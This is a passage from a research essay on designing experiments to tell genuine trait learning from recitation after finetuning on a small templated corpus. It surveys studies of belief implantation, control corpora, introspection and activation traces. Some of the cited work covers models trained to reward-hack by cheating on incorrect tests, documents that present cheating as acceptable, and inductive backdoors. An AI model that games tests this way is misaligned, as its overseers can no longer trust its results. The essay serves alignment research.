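| Instruction to distrust the training | Belief falls sharply | Belief is weak | Belief falls slightly |
| Debate | Often gives up the fact | Belief is weak | Usually keeps the fact |

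Synthetic document finetuning was less successful with blatantly false claims. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. For a mixture of facts implanted in Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference, at least up to 1,200 tokens. The scores exclude answers that the judge found favoured neither version of the fact.

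Prompting did about as well as SDF on practical tasks, although the prompted model often dropped the fact under pressure. Testing only what a model does therefore can't show that a belief is deep. But the researcher can use prompting to check her own tests, by instructing the starting model to be cautious and asking it to write the pension software. If the defaults don't change, the task is too insensitive to detect caution in the finetuned model.

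In the debate test, a model that answered every objection with "The right decision was to leave it well alone" would never change its position, so a judge could score it as perfectly robust even though it might only be reciting. The researcher should therefore grade both whether the model still advises caution and whether each reply addresses the objection. The opponent also shouldn't improve the odds during the debate, because a cautious adviser might reasonably accept a better gamble.

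### Tests of traits and of later learning

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini 3 Flash is closer to the cautious model because it concerns traits. The team wrote a document listing desirable traits and trained the model first on articles, emails and forum threads describing a Gemini with those traits, then on conversations that demonstrated them. The conversations were single requests for advice on difficult matters. The safety tests were deliberately different:

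- The model played a therapist while another model, as a client with delusions, tried to get it to agree with them.
- It worked with tools under strong pressure to break rules in order to meet a target.
- It handled emails in a scenario that threatened its autonomy or conflicted with its goal.
- An auditor had five turns to provoke a violation of a particular trait and could change tactics after each reply.

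Training on the conversations improved the results on all these tests, mildly on some and significantly on others, and training on the documents improved most of them. This is good evidence that training can instil a trait that carries over to unfamiliar situations. It doesn't show that six templates would do the same, because the team used a stronger model to write and revise the examples and removed those with very similar prompts. Some trait violations also appear only over several turns, so a single reply can't show, for instance, whether the cautious model abandons its advice when a user objects.

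Even with such varied data, Gemini copied surface habits. When the team filtered out examples with stock openings, direct verdicts on the user's premise fell from 52 to 41 per cent of answers, and emotionally validating openings fell from 26 to 20 per cent. A model can acquire both a trait and the style of its training text.

A harder test is whether an implanted belief affects what the model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this view in direct answers, applied it to related tasks and defended it in debate. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose tests were incorrect, so it could pass them only by cheating.

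Training that teaches a model to cheat can make it misbehave more widely, and an instruction saying that cheating is acceptable in that setting can prevent this. Training on documents with the same message did not protect the model, though it should have if the model had absorbed the message. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents or the instruction.

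The documents did have an effect in a second experiment, where about 19,000 of them described reward hackers as judging actions by their outcomes. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on these documents gave that kind of moral reasoning significantly more often. The starting model showed no such increase after the same reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny suggest that SDF can create a new association more easily than it can override an old one. They tested only one model family and one training environment, so this explanation is tentative.

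The researcher could adapt this test by briefly training the cautious model and the starting model on a game in which safe and risky strategies earn the same on average. If the cautious model settles on the safe strategy more often than the starting model does, its caution affects how it learns. She should choose a realistic game if she can. Jose and Stastny cite an OpenAI project by Korbak and colleagues in which the benefits of training on alignment documents appeared in tests close to the documents but disappeared in more realistic ones.

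### Control corpora

A distant test can show that finetuning changed the model without showing that the cautious content caused the change. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* is an example, and its data are the closest published match to the invented corpus. Owen Terry finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for four epochs on 99 examples, each pairing a question about its favourite sports team with an answer naming a team from the American South. He trained another copy on 98 examples naming teams from coastal states. He expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

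Both models' political answers changed a good deal, but mostly in the same way. Both often rated their support for the immigration agency ICE at 0 out of 9, where the starting model gave 5, and both supported gun rights more than before. If Terry had tested only the southern model, he could have taken its shift on guns as confirming his hypothesis. The southern model also once rated gay marriage at 1 and, when asked to explain why, replied that it had meant 9. Terry suggests that the training may simply have taught the models to state opinions, or made them less coherent.

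For the cautious model, a control corpus should keep as much of the original as possible and change one thing. These are the most useful ones, each with 300 documents and 36,000 tokens:

| Corpus | Change |
|---|---|
| Neutral | The same stories and slots, but the moral is about which colour to paint a door |
| Reversed | The same stories, but the right decision is to take the gamble |
| Many wordings | The same six situations and advice, but each document has its own text |
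| Third party | The advice is attributed to a savings club, and the narrator takes no side |
| Synonym | "Steer clear of it" replaces "leave it well alone" |

If the neutral corpus also makes the model choose safer pension settings, the cause is probably something about training on short moral tales. The reversed corpus can mislead on the money questions, because a model trained on it could also recite its templates. Recitation is much less likely on the lottery choices, so comparing the original and reversed models is more informative there.

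The corpus with many wordings tests whether repetition kept the model from generalising. Berglund and colleagues' models began to act on descriptions of chatbots only when the training data included paraphrases of them. If the model trained on many wordings does better on distant tests but no better on the money questions, the templates probably taught mostly wording. Both corpora must have the same number of tokens, or the gain might come from extra training text.

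If the stories attribute the advice to a savings club and the narrator takes no side, a model that recites should pick it up almost as readily as when the narrator gives it, since the words and their frequency hardly change. A model that learned caution because the stories endorsed it should be less cautious after training on the savings club version. However, changing who made a claim had little effect on the facts Slocum and colleagues implanted, so similar results for the two corpora would not prove recitation.

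The researcher can use the synonym corpus to check whether answers change with the key phrase. If "steer clear of it" replaces "leave it well alone" in the answers, those words came from the corpus. This also resolves some false positives in the overlap search, where the model might already have known a common phrase. If the model has learned caution from the meaning of the templates, its lottery choices should stay the same whichever phrase the corpus uses. If they change, the effect depends on a particular phrase.

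With the original corpus and three runs of each, the design takes 18 training runs. At 188 updates per run, that is 3,384 updates, fewer than the 5,000 in a typical run by Slocum and colleagues. The main comparisons are as follows:

1. Compare the original model with the starting model on all five tests, to see where the effect ends.
2. Compare it with the neutral and reversed models on lottery choices and practical tasks, to see whether the cautious content matters.
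3. Compare it with the many-wordings model on every test beyond new slot values, to see what repetition changes.
4. Compare it with the third-party model on the same tests, and with the synonym model on both wording and choices.

Each test needs more than forty questions. The researcher needs about 135 independent questions per model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 35 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With forty questions, the researcher could reliably detect a rise from 20 per cent only if it reached about 48 per cent. Asking each model the same questions can reduce the number needed.

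Models should also have learned the trained behaviour about equally well before she compares them. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often finetuned models showed a trait inside and outside the subject of their training. The two rates followed an approximate line,

Φ⁻¹(rate outside) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(rate inside),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Much the same line fitted models from the Qwen and Llama families. Changes to the learning rate or length of training mostly moved models along the line, so weaker behaviour elsewhere often meant only that a model had learned less to begin with.

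The researcher can therefore compare checkpoints with the same caution score on the money questions. If a similar line holds for caution, a reciting model should fall well below it, because recitation raises the score on money questions but does little to the score on other subjects. Other changes to training could also put a model below the line. For unsafe behaviour, Mukherjee and colleagues found that training only the later layers made the line less steep.

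### Training text that never states the trait

A researcher can rule out recitation more directly by choosing training text that never states the trait. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models only on risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risky. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, the training examples did not label either option as the risky one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one such model, asked about its predisposition when choosing between lotteries, answered "Risk-seeking". The model could not have copied this description from its training examples, because they never described the choice.

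The result holds in other models. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, finetuned Gemma 2 9B on risky choices and asked it questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety. All its answers matched its training. In a similar experiment with insecure code, 85 per cent did. A rank-1 LoRA on a single layer was enough in both cases. When they replaced the internal change learned from risky choices with one learned from insecure code, only about a tenth of the answers to the risk questions matched, so the questions themselves don't explain the result.

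*Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, another 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, provides stronger evidence of breadth. A model finetuned on nineteenth-century bird names also wrote about other subjects as if it were in that period. The list of birds didn't contain those sentences, so the model must have drawn on what it already knew about the period.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) studied a similar ability, using facts that models could infer only by combining many documents. In one task, the training data gave distances and directions between a city with a code name and other cities, and the model had to name the hidden city. This ability is less reliable than the best examples suggest. When *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* repeated the city task with Gemma 3 12B, LoRA on all layers had almost no success, while LoRA on one well-chosen layer worked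 better. The team thinks the smaller change avoided overfitting.

The same work offers an explanation for the successes. In many cases, LoRA had learned to add roughly the same vector, or list of numbers, to the model's internal activations whatever the text was about. This pushed the model towards a general concept, such as risk, which then affected both its choices and its description of itself. For a model trained on safe choices, the researchers looked up the words that the vector promoted most. The top ten included "cautious", "cautions" and words for reducing or lowering in several languages, but also "clarinet", which has no obvious link to caution.

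That list should worry the researcher slightly, because the safe option in a lottery often has the smaller prize, and a model that had merely learned to prefer smaller numbers might also favour words such as "lowering". A constant push towards one concept could make the model too cautious about bicycle bells. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a result that such a push can't easily explain. Plunkett and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o to make decisions with randomly chosen weights for different attributes, and found that it could report those weights accurately.

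The cautious-adviser study could use this method with a second corpus of 300 choices. Each document would describe two options without words such as "safe", "certain" or "risk", and end with the letter of the safer one. The letter should be A half the time, and the safer option should sometimes have the larger prize, so that neither the letter nor the smaller number predicts the answer. In a matching corpus, each document would end with the letter of the riskier option. If models finetuned on the two corpora later described themselves differently and gave different advice about the food truck, recitation could not account for the difference.

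This would show that a small corpus can teach caution, but not that the original corpus, which states the rule outright, had done so.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also examine activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that use activations to distinguish true statements from false ones. These probes usually classified false facts implanted by SDF or prompting as true. The researchers then trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The stricter probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted by SDF, including all those about events after the model's training data ended.

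The stricter probes may not have been detecting disbelief. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the researchers suspect that the probes relied on this. Sutradhar and Roger instead measured how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in a model's middle layers while it discussed a false fact. Their models, trained to believe facts placed in the prompt, showed little sign of regarding those facts as false. Neither method transfers directly to caution, since a preference is not true or false.

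Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a method that applies to any finetuning. They ran a finetuned model and its starting model on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. They then looked for words associated with the average difference or added it to the finetuned model's activations as it generated text. For a model finetuned on risky financial advice, the associated words included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

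The team tested 33 model organisms in this way. An AI investigator given these results and five exchanges with each model identified at least the broad subject of training for 91 per cent of them. Without the activation differences, it did so for only 39 per cent, even with fifty exchanges.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting to something that all the training documents share. To test this, they removed the trace while the model was running and kept the rest of the change from finetuning:

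h_new = P · h_starting + (1 − P) · h_finetuned,

where h is an activation and P keeps only the part that lies along the trace. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their finetuning documents. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary web text, as the overfitting explanation implies, but Gemma 3 1B became worse at that as well.

Mixing in web text mostly removed the traces. With 40,000 training documents, even 4,000 web texts weakened them considerably, and with 80,000 the text produced by adding the difference was close to normal. In Llama 3.2 1B, 4,000 web texts were already enough, but the model was also less likely to treat the implanted facts as true. Training on fewer documents had a similar drawback. A trace may therefore disappear because the model overfitted less, or because it learned less of what the researcher wanted to teach.

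A readable trace is good evidence of what a model was finetuned on, which helps an examiner who lacks the training data, but it can't show that the model is reciting. One of the 33 models had trained only on sequences of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. Its trace still pointed clearly to cats, even though the training data had no sentence about cats for it to repeat. Other models had trained on harmful advice on narrow subjects and then misbehaved on much broader ones.

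*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* attributes a model's generalisation to a nearly constant change in its activations, while Minder and colleagues interpret a similar change as overfitting. Both could be right, because a change that makes the model more cautious would help it predict 300 cautious documents and also affect its answers to unrelated questions. The cautious model would probably have a trace associated with savings and risk whether it had learned a preference or only six passages.

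Removing the trace and repeating the behavioural tests would be more informative than reading it. If the model stopped reciting the templates but still preferred the certain 35 euros to the gamble, its caution would not depend on whatever produced the recitations. If it stopped doing both, the result would be weak evidence either way, because one change in activations could produce both the memorised sentences and the preference. Nobody seems to have tried this with a templated corpus.
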